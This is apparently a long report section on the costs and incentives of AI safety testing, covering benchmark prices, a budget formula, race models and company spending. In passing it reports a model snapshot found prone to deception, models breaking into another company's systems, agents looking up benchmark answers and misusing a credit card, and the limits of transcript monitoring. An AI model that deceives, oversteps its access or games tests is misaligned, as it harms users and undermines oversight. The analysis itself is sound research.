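The $5 in the example is a round number, and real prices vary enormously. The best public accounts come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton-led project that tests agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. These are mostly tests of ability, but a safety test of similar length would have a similar computing bill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used a later version of the data and found that testing one agent on eight of the benchmarks cost a median of about $800 in model usage fees.

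Long tasks cost far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) includes figures for PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. Each attempt costs about $400 in model fees, plus another $66 for a second model to grade it. The 30,000 runs needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 would cost about $55,000 at HAL's average price and about $14 million at PaperBench's.

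Most published scores come from a single pass through the benchmark. This can be misleading, because an agent that succeeds at 60% of tasks on one try may succeed at only 25% if it has to complete each task eight times in a row. Hugging Face calculates that repeating all of HAL eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000. Evaluators also lose money to mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues had to discard results they had already paid for after they found that test data had leaked into the examples used by one customer service agent.

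Spending a lot on an evaluation doesn't guarantee a good test. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent that cost $1,577 to run completed 40% of the tasks, while a different combination of model and software completed 42% for $171. If a developer reports only how much it spent on evaluations, readers therefore learn little about how thoroughly it tested.

### What people cost

Many test results mean little without a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks. RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, has seven tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Hugging Face estimates that one pass by an agent costs between $140 and $840 in computing. The human baseline took 71 attempts by experts, or up to 568 hours of work. At an illustrative $100 an hour, that work would cost up to $56,800, not counting recruitment or the computing the experts used. METR can reuse the baseline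 for later models, but only while the tasks remain hard enough to be informative.

Laboratory trials are the most expensive human studies whose price is public. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and frontier models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants were paid hourly to practice on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks.

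The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), or about $12,400 per participant. METR compares this with the estimated costs of two sets of biology questions, $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and argues that cost is less of a barrier than people might assume. Most of the costs are fixed, so giving the same participants another model to use adds little.

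But the $1.9 million trial didn't give a clear answer, largely because rare successes, like rare failures, take a large sample to measure. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few did in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Raising that chance to the 90% they had aimed for would take almost 900 participants, by the formula they used to plan the trial. The AI group did tend to get further through the steps of each task, which suggests a smaller benefit.

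Time is also a problem. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by then developers had released stronger models. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study with Los Alamos National Laboratory employees, warns that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run.

### What an unpublished software flaw costs

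Cybersecurity evaluators may need to buy the security flaws they use as test material. If a flaw is already public, a model's training data may describe it, so a good score could reflect memory more than skill. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp to build a harder version of a popular benchmark from serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios in July 2026 that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

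A hypothetical benchmark of 40 flaws would therefore cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. If the model exploited none of them, the tester could say only that the model's success rate on similar flaws was below about 7%. A flaw also loses its value for testing once somebody publishes it. One AI company suggested to Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would be cheaper, but an evaluator could hardly let an unreleased model attack strangers' systems.

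### Which costs rise and which fall

Several costs rise as models improve. Stronger models can attempt longer tasks, such as the browser attack that took GPT-6 Astra 29 hours, and every extra hour uses more computing. Once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, someone has to write a harder one, and the experts who can do that are rarer and more expensive. Human baselines also become more expensive, because a task that challenges the model may take a specialist days.

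Other costs are falling. Kapoor and colleagues built software that runs tests on hundreds of machines at once, cutting the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Previously, setting up a single benchmark could take someone a week. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the price of reaching a given level of ability is also dropping fast. But safety evaluators mostly test the newest models, which tend to be expensive. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $75 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while the much weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.40.

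Researchers can also shrink some question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. For agents, the reduction is only a factor of 2 to 3.5, according to Hugging Face. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting how an agent's run will end and stopping it early.

These shortcuts are good for comparing models but much less useful for ruling out rare failures. One project cut a benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 and could still estimate the full score to within about 2%. But if the questions were safety tests and the model passed them all, the same cut would raise the upper bound on its failure rate from about 1 in 4,700 to 1 in 33. An evaluator who stops a run early will also miss any harmful action the agent would have taken after that point.

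Sharing results avoids this drawback. Developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for almost the same test, because most of them publish only a final score. If they released the full records, others could check them for new problems or add runs to the total. Hugging Face estimates that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking benchmarks combined. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the saving.

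### Compared with the cost of a frontier model

Suppose a developer bought one of everything for a single release.

| Item | Price | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million | January 2026, rough estimate by Brundage and colleagues |
| Laboratory trial with novices | $1.9 million | February 2026, actual cost reported by METR |
| 40 unpublished software flaws | $4 million | July 2026, top of the range EquiStamp's chief executive gave |
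| Human baseline of 568 hours | $57,000 | Size of METR's baseline, at an illustrative $100 an hour |
| One model's share of HAL, run eight times | $36,000 | 2025, calculated from the reported total |
| 30,000 automated safety tests | $150,000 | Illustrative $5 a run |
| **Total** | **About $7.1 million** | |

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on computing for research and training. The whole list, at $7.1 million, comes to less than 0.2% of that computing bill. Tightening the bound from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million would raise the total to about $22 million, or just over 0.5%. For a single model that cost $50 million to $100 million to train, the range Hugging Face uses for frontier models, $7.1 million is between 7% and 14% of the training cost.

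The list leaves out the developer's own safety staff and doesn't show what companies actually spend. But the prices suggest that a frontier developer could afford far more testing than most outsiders can. The developer is probably limited less by money than by how many skilled people it has and how many weeks remain before launch.

Cost is a serious obstacle for universities. One pass through GAIA, a test of general assistants, can cost $2,829, which Hugging Face notes may be more than a graduate student's travel budget for the year. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three passes each, would cost more than $150,000. OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench that skips running the code, because many groups can't afford the full one. *EarlyEval* points out that even a few hundred dollars per pass adds up when researchers have to repeat a test dozens of times while developing a method.

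Academics can still do useful work on common failures. About 300 tests with no failures are enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, which costs $1,500 at $5 a run and much less for simple questions. Academics can also design better tests, or study the records that others have paid for. Kapoor and colleagues published all of their agents' logs, including cases where agents looked up the answers online and charged flights to the wrong credit card. But a university that wants to check a company's claim about a one-in-a-million failure needs either a very large grant or the company's help.

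## Why a developer's best budget can be smaller than society's

A frontier developer could easily pay for $7.1 million of tests and audits, but it might not profit from doing so. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers, and the developer will pay for only a fraction of the damage. Economists call the rest an external cost. Testing also takes time, and a developer that launches late may lose sales to a rival. A simple economic model shows how these two costs can shrink a budget even when the managers are rational and know the risk exactly.

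### A formula for the best budget

Suppose a developer spends b million dollars on testing and fixes what the tests find. With no testing, the chance of a disaster is p0. Each extra million removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains, so the chance after testing is p0·exp(−kb), where k measures how effective the testing is. The disaster would cost L million dollars in total, and the developer would bear a share s of that. Each dollar of testing also delays the launch, which costs the developer another c dollars. Its expected cost is:

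(1 + c)b + s·L·p0·exp(−kb)

The first term rises with the budget and the second falls. The total is lowest where one more dollar of testing costs exactly as much as it saves:

1 + c = k·s·L·p0·exp(−kb)

Solving for b gives the best budget:

b* = ln(k·p0·s·L / (1 + c)) / k

If k·p0·s·L is less than 1 + c, this is negative and the best budget is zero, because even the first dollar costs more than it saves.

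If p0 = 0.02, k = 0.2 and L = 10,000, there is a 2% chance of a $10 billion disaster, and each $1 million of testing removes about 18% of the remaining risk. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model.

| Share of loss borne (s) | Delay cost per dollar (c) | Best budget | Remaining chance of disaster | Expected loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $18.4 million | 0.05% | $5 million |
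| 1 | 1 | $15.0 million | 0.1% | $10 million |
| 0.05 | 0 | $3.5 million | 1% | $100 million |
| 0.05 | 1 | Zero | 2% | $200 million |

Society bears the entire loss, so its best budget is $18.4 million if delay costs nothing. A developer that bears 5% of the loss spends $3.5 million, which saves $15 million on testing but adds $95 million to everyone's expected losses. Delay can also cost society, since people wait longer for a useful product. The same delay cost lowers society's best budget to only $15.0 million but reduces the developer's to zero.

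Higher stakes don't close the gap. If the disaster would cost $100 billion and delay is free, society's best budget rises to $30.0 million and the developer's to $15.0 million, so they are still $15 million apart.

The formula is probably too optimistic about testing, because it assumes enough money could remove almost all the risk. Tests that don't resemble real use leave some risk at any budget. The $10 billion loss is also tiny compared with the disasters some economists consider. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the figure at 10% of consumption or more, even if the chance of catastrophe is at the bottom of the range AI experts give. These estimates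 cover every way of reducing the risk, and testing's share should depend on how well it works, which is k in the formula.

### Liability, insurance, reputation and competition

Liability raises s by making the developer pay for a larger share of the harm. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. A developer worth $2 billion can cover at most a fifth of a $10 billion disaster, so its best budget is at most $10.4 million when delay costs nothing.

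Liability also works badly if the developer underestimates the risk. A developer that bears the whole loss but believes the initial chance of disaster is 0.2%, when it is really 2%, would spend only $6.9 million. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that taxes on harm fail for a similar reason, since a regulator can't observe what developers believe. It proposes that the regulator either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users and use the results to decide on a wider release. The paper's 2023 version found that mandatory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome when testing is cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the harm.

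Insurance can raise or lower the budget. If an insurer covers the whole loss for a fixed premium, s falls to zero and the developer has no financial reason to test. If the premium falls as tests reduce the risk, testing saves the developer money. That requires an insurer willing to price the risk (some proposals would have insurers pay the evaluators too), but Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

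A damaged reputation costs a developer money even if nobody sues. For small, visible faults, such as a chatbot insulting customers, the lost sales may exceed the harm to the victims, making s greater than 1. Reputation is much weaker protection against harms that are delayed or hard to trace, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies have less incentive to prevent them.

Competition mainly raises c, the business lost to delay per dollar of testing. If $1 million of testing delays a launch by a day, and that day costs $10 million in lost business, c is 10. Even a developer that bore the whole $10 billion loss would then spend only $6.5 million on testing. But c varies between tests. Automated tests that run alongside other preparations may add no delay, while an eight-week human study could hold up the whole launch.

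The formula also assumes that the developer buys the tests that reduce risk most. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that a developer responding to pressure from regulators, staff or the public will buy whatever satisfies them. A larger budget may then pay for tests that are easy to explain but not very informative.

### When several developers race

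The c in the formula is fixed, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, so e measures how much it minds losing.

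Suppose the teams don't know their own capability or anyone else's. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much (e = 1/2), they choose full safety.

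External costs don't explain this result, because the disaster wipes out every team's payoff. The teams take the risk because they could lose the race by being cautious. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumed instead that the risk falls only on the developer that skips safety precautions. The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) made the same assumption and had people play a two-player race. Players who fell behind turned to unsafe moves, even though they alone bore the added risk. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if other people had borne it.

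*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a choice closer to a budget, in which each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. With more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected payoff. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). When there are few competitors, giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk, because the firms then have enough for both safety and speed.

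*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of the extra risk in an AI race comes from the contest for market leadership and how much from the harm each laboratory imposes on the others. In its model, three laboratories race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. Removing the contest before the harm to others closes over 90% of the difference in risk, but the contest's contribution is 65% when averaged over both orders of removal. If racing at full speed carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, that average falls to 44%, so the harm to others matters slightly more than the contest.

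These percentages depend heavily on the inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest to the level that would make the laboratories race that fast.

Gan also estimates that forcing every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% of its computing power to 25% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. The effect is modest partly because Gan assumes that five times as much computing power makes safety research only 1.6 times as productive. The estimate is for safety research in general, so it is weak evidence about evaluations, which might have higher or lower returns.

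### Whether fear of disaster restrains a race

Rivals might slow down without a rule requiring it if the danger is great enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that adjust their speed as they go, where the risk depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge. Of the two strategies it compares, only racing is stable when the risk is low, only restraint is stable when it is high, and both are possible in between. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, players race however large the catastrophe would be. The loser of the race suffers the catastrophe too, so a larger one gives nobody a reason to let a rival go first.

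Much depends on whether the firms can see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information instead increases the danger. If two teams with μ and e equal to 1 know their capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. But those teams choose their safety level only once, so neither can reward the other for being careful. Real developers release models every few months and can respond to one another, which favours transparency, provided that they trust what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that sufficiently distrust each other's rationality race until disaster strikes.

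*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers a firm that can release its system now, or test it for one period and release it later if the test finds nothing. Releasing the system reveals whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. Under these assumptions, a single firm that values the next period as much as the present one has no use for a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe systems. It either releases the system at once or never does. This matches the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that the only way to address the risks is to "ship product and learn" (quoted by Guerreiro and colleagues). The argument is much weaker if the system could cause a disaster that the firm can't undo by withdrawing it.

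With two firms, the first to release keeps more than half of the market, so both may release early even if a perfect test is available and both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues also find the opposite problem when the two systems are similar. Each firm can then learn from the other's release whether its own system is likely to be safe, so each may wait for the other to take the risk.

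Making a developer pay for all the harm it causes may not be best, because a firm that does so but receives only part of the benefit will be too cautious. If consumers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the developer receives a quarter of the total benefit, and the best liability is a quarter of the harm.

### The case that customers pay for safety

Unlike these race models, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) includes customers who would pay more for a safer product. One company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies lose money when the chatbot gives bad legal advice, so they will pay higher fees for a safer model. Competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. But the provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain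 over fees and doesn't capture the full value of its work.

Testing can also find faults that would have cost the developer money. If each dollar of testing saves g dollars in refunds, repairs and lost contracts, the 1 + c in the formula becomes 1 + c − g. In the last row of the table, g = 1 would cancel the cost of delay and raise the budget from zero to $3.5 million. If g is larger than 1 + c, testing saves the developer more than it costs until the commercially costly faults run out.

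Some behaviour fits this view. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, as a voluntary trial of the kind many people had thought implausible. The Civitas Institute, a Texas think tank, argues that competition can produce well-behaved AI if customers understand the risks, and that disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 help inform them.

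Customer demand gives developers little incentive to prevent harm to others, because customers pay to avoid their own losses. A travel agency has good reason to care about bad legal advice but little reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a virus. Tsoy's analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, so it doesn't contradict the race models, which are mostly about catastrophes.

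Shared research is another reason for optimism, since a developer can use a better test without paying to invent it. If testing becomes twice as effective, so that k rises to 0.4, the developer in the third row still spends $3.5 million but halves the remaining risk to 0.5%. However, GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* warns that the systems companies deploy after a safety breakthrough may be as risky as the ones they deployed before it. A developer could use the breakthrough to release a more powerful model sooner. The formula leaves this out because it assumes the developer chooses only how much to test and has already decided what to build.

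### What researchers would have to measure

Researchers could estimate each quantity in the formula. For s, they could compare what companies lost after past incidents, in compensation, fines and sales, with the total harm. For k, they could plant known faults in a model and count how many a testing team finds with different budgets. For c, they could use developers' sales forecasts for early and late launches. They could also check prices and contracts to see whether customers pay more for a safer model of similar ability.

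The most useful way to check whether competition reduces testing would be to compare launches of models with similar risk. If it does, a developer will test less when a rival is about to release a model than when it has no close rival. Reports of shortened testing fit that prediction, but they can't confirm it without figures from launches that weren't rushed.

Researchers would need these figures separately for each kind of harm. A developer may have strong commercial reasons to test whether its model invents facts, but weak ones to test whether it helps someone build a biological weapon. Its total evaluation budget could therefore grow every year while the part that protects people who aren't its customers shrinks.

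## What AI companies spend on safety testing, in money, staff, computing and weeks

Economists can model how competition shrinks a testing budget, but checking the models against real companies requires figures that the companies mostly keep private. The public evidence varies in reliability. Company filings deserve the most trust, because misleading investors in them risks legal penalties. Other company statements, such as blog posts and system cards, rarely come with supporting records. Press reports based on unnamed staff can reveal what a company would prefer to hide, but readers can't question the sources. Outside estimates are only as reliable as their assumptions, and evaluators usually know only about their own access.

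### Money

The best financial document on any frontier developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US markets regulator on October 26 to sell shares to the public. According to its cover pages, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its work affects. This duty doesn't require the company to spend a minimum amount on safety.

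The main cost is computing. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amendment to the filing on November 2 added the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to $18.8 billion, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors. Neither account includes a separate figure for safety or testing, though the 335-page prospectus may contain one.

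The prospectus does discuss safety as a business risk. According to Sacra, it warns that stronger safeguards can limit what Anthropic deploys or delay its releases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the company is downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors have no figure they could use to check either the filing or that conclusion.

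Epoch AI's spending breakdown, the source of the $9.7 billion total for Anthropic given earlier, also covers two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
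| Computing to serve customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including all other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included above | 27% | 15% |
| **Total spending** | **$9.7 billion** | **$314 million** | **$312 million** |
| **Kind of source** | Outside estimate from press reports | Company filing | Company filing |

Epoch AI calls its figures for Anthropic somewhat speculative, and they now look low. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported that a leaked draft of the prospectus showed 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. These figures imply operating costs of about $12.7 billion, roughly 30% more than Epoch AI's total.

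Better totals still wouldn't reveal the evaluation budget, because its costs are spread across several rows of the table. The cost of the chips that run a test belongs in the first row, the pay of the engineer who designs it in the third, and an outside specialist's fee probably in the fourth.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show costs of $34 billion against revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and also one of its investors. The journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, rightly treats the figures as reported and not filed.

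The newer totals strengthen the earlier finding that a frontier developer can afford far more testing. The $7.1 million package of tests and audits priced earlier would be about 0.04% of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the first nine months of 2026. That bill has also fallen relative to revenue, from $2.51 for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates from the filing.

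### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise covered the team's research in general, and evaluation was only part of that.

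The pledge could be read as promising very different amounts. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023 and used 1,000 over the next four years. Read literally, the pledge committed 20 units, or 2% of the computing used. A reader who took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing would have expected 200. OpenAI also didn't set yearly amounts, so it could leave most of the computing until the fourth year and still meet the pledge.

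Leike, who ran the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get the computing it needed. Days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had never come close to supplying 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Leike gave no figures, but his public complaint makes the unnamed sources more believable.

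Sutskever left in the same week as Leike. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved the remaining members into other research groups.

That summer, several US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. The company replied that the 20% had always applied to safety work across the company, not just to one team. The original announcement partly supports this, because it promised the computing to an effort that other teams would contribute to, but that effort was about controlling superintelligence. If all safety work counts, the 20% might include the computing used to filter harmful requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have needed anyway. OpenAI didn't say how much computing it had supplied so far, and the four years don't end until July 2027.

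### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI took about 12%.

The estimate comes from the company and covers a single week, so a large training run that started or finished that week could have changed it considerably. The total also leaves out the computing used to serve customers, so safety's share of all of Anthropic's computing could be smaller. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so its share of computing doesn't measure the overall effort. The caveat is reasonable, since a researcher who spends a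 month reading a model's answers uses hardly any computing.

Still, 6% would come to about $250 million if applied to the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on research computing in 2025. That is 35 times the cost of the package of tests and audits. The 6% doesn't separate alignment research, which tries to make models behave well, from testing whether they do, and most of the money could be for the research.

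Comparing the 6% with OpenAI's 20% also can't show which company cares more about safety, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic measured a share of the computing its researchers used in one week.

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring for its riskiest internal work. OpenAI said the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This figure is separate from the company's earlier 20% pledge. If the monitoring covered a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the total computing bill would rise by 2%. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

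Figures for a single evaluation are rarer than percentages, but more useful. OpenAI reported using 200,000 GPU-hours for part of its jailbreak search on GPT-6 Astra, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour. Another developer could plan a search of the same size from the number of GPU-hours, but not from a percentage of an undisclosed total.

### Staff

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which grades developers on public evidence and their answers to a survey, has no separate grade for a company's resources. Its December 2025 edition, which gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, covers six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A developer could therefore do well with a small testing team that documents its work carefully.

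Developers sometimes report how many outside testers they used. According to its system cards, OpenAI used more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 and more than 100 outside red teamers, from 29 countries, to test GPT-4o in 2024. These counts don't show how much time each person spent testing.

The most specific figure for permanent staff came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. He told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, and that departures had left about 16. He spoke on the record, but he was estimating and had already left the company. His figure also covers long-term safety research and probably leaves out many of the people who test products before launch.

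In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year, plus shares, for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks. At that salary, $7.1 million would pay fewer than 13 people for a year, although most testers presumably earn less.

Even a rich company like Anthropic has staff review only a small fraction of the transcripts flagged when it monitors its own AI agents. IT之家 reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and that staff review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, which is about 1 in 2,000. Whether that is enough depends on how well the software ranks the flagged transcripts, which someone could test by planting bad ones among them.

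### Time

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that testers had about six months to test it. By April 2025, OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days, according to eight people familiar with the work. Some testers had less than a week for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released that month. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

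Fifteen months later, several testers told Axios much the same about frontier developers in general, and said that some testing periods had shrunk from weeks to days. The table lists these reports alongside evaluators' accounts of their own access.

| Model | Release | Tester | Time with the model before release | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside testers | About six months | Press report, unnamed people |
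| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, with an earlier version | Evaluator's report |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Evaluator's report |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some other testers | Less than a week | Press report, unnamed people |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | Research paper by Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | AISI | Length not reported; AISI could not properly test the final configuration | Press report |
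| Several unnamed models | 2026 | Outside testers | Days in some cases, previously weeks | Press report, mostly unnamed people |

The rows on o3 show why a single figure for testing time can mislead. METR had three weeks while other testers had less than a week, so a company could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. All the 2025 testing windows of known length are far shorter than GPT-4's, and most are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU Code gives as an example, although the Code also counts preparation and analysis.

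GPT-4's six months are a high benchmark for testing time, however, because OpenAI also spent them improving the model and had no comparable predecessor whose tests it could reuse. A developer that now releases a new version every few months can reuse much of its test software, though old tests won't cover new abilities.

Developers' internal schedules are even harder to reconstruct. Constantin reports that tests of the unreleased Astra returned strong results on August 7, 2026, and that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in the company's own framework. OpenAI released Astra 27 days later, on September 3. The full testing period was longer, because testing had started earlier, on snapshots from training. Besides the two-week pause in some of its training, OpenAI put its largest planned run on hold.

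Finding out how long outside testers had access to a model is often difficult. METR's public list of its evaluation reports includes nine from 2025 and two from 2026, which cover GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The list gives each report's date and whether the developer took part, but not how long METR had access. Three of the 2025 reports cover Chinese models that METR tested without any company involvement. Anyone could download those models, so METR didn't need permission or have to fit its tests into a launch schedule.

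### Slow access and late access

A week of access to a model can allow much less than a week of testing. Axios reports that evaluators often share one rate-limited connection to a developer's model and quickly reach the limit. If five evaluators equally split the 500 questions an hour in the earlier example, the test of 50,000 questions would take each of them 500 hours instead of 100, or almost three weeks without a break. In a five-day window, each could ask only 12,000 questions. Even if every answer was safe, the rule of three could put the upper bound on the failure rate no lower than 1 in 4,000.

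Raising the cap would use some of the developer's computing but wouldn't delay the launch, so this should be among the easiest shortages to fix. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, thinks these limits persist because access is voluntary. In his view, evaluators get short windows and slow connections because they have to stay on good terms with the companies. The anonymous complaints in the press fit his explanation, though unnamed sources may also exaggerate.

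Outside evaluators have little time to test a model if they get access late, but if they get it early, they are testing an unfinished version. METR had both problems with GPT-4.5, because it had only a week and was working with an earlier version. An evaluator can reduce the problem by testing an early snapshot thoroughly and then repeating a sample of the tests on the final model. The developer has to leave a few days for this after it stops changing the model.

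### How the companies answer

OpenAI defended its shorter tests to the Financial Times by saying that automation had made them more efficient. This is plausible, and outsiders can check part of it if a developer publishes its test questions and the number of runs, since anyone can then repeat the tests on the released model and compare the results. But automation mostly speeds up the search for failures that somebody has already thought of. Testers also need time to work out what to look for. The GPT-4 abilities took two months to find, and running the known tests faster wouldn't necessarily have exposed them.

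Companies also point out that they begin testing well before a model is finished. This can leave much more time to fix problems than testing in the final week would. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found it so prone to deception that Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version. Anthropic reported addressing the problem before launch.

In response to the objection that the finished model may differ, OpenAI told the Financial Times that the snapshots it had tested were essentially the same as the models it released. Checking this requires access to both versions, and usually only the developer has the older one. Outsiders could check it cheaply if developers kept the tested snapshot available for a few months and let evaluators run the same questions on both.

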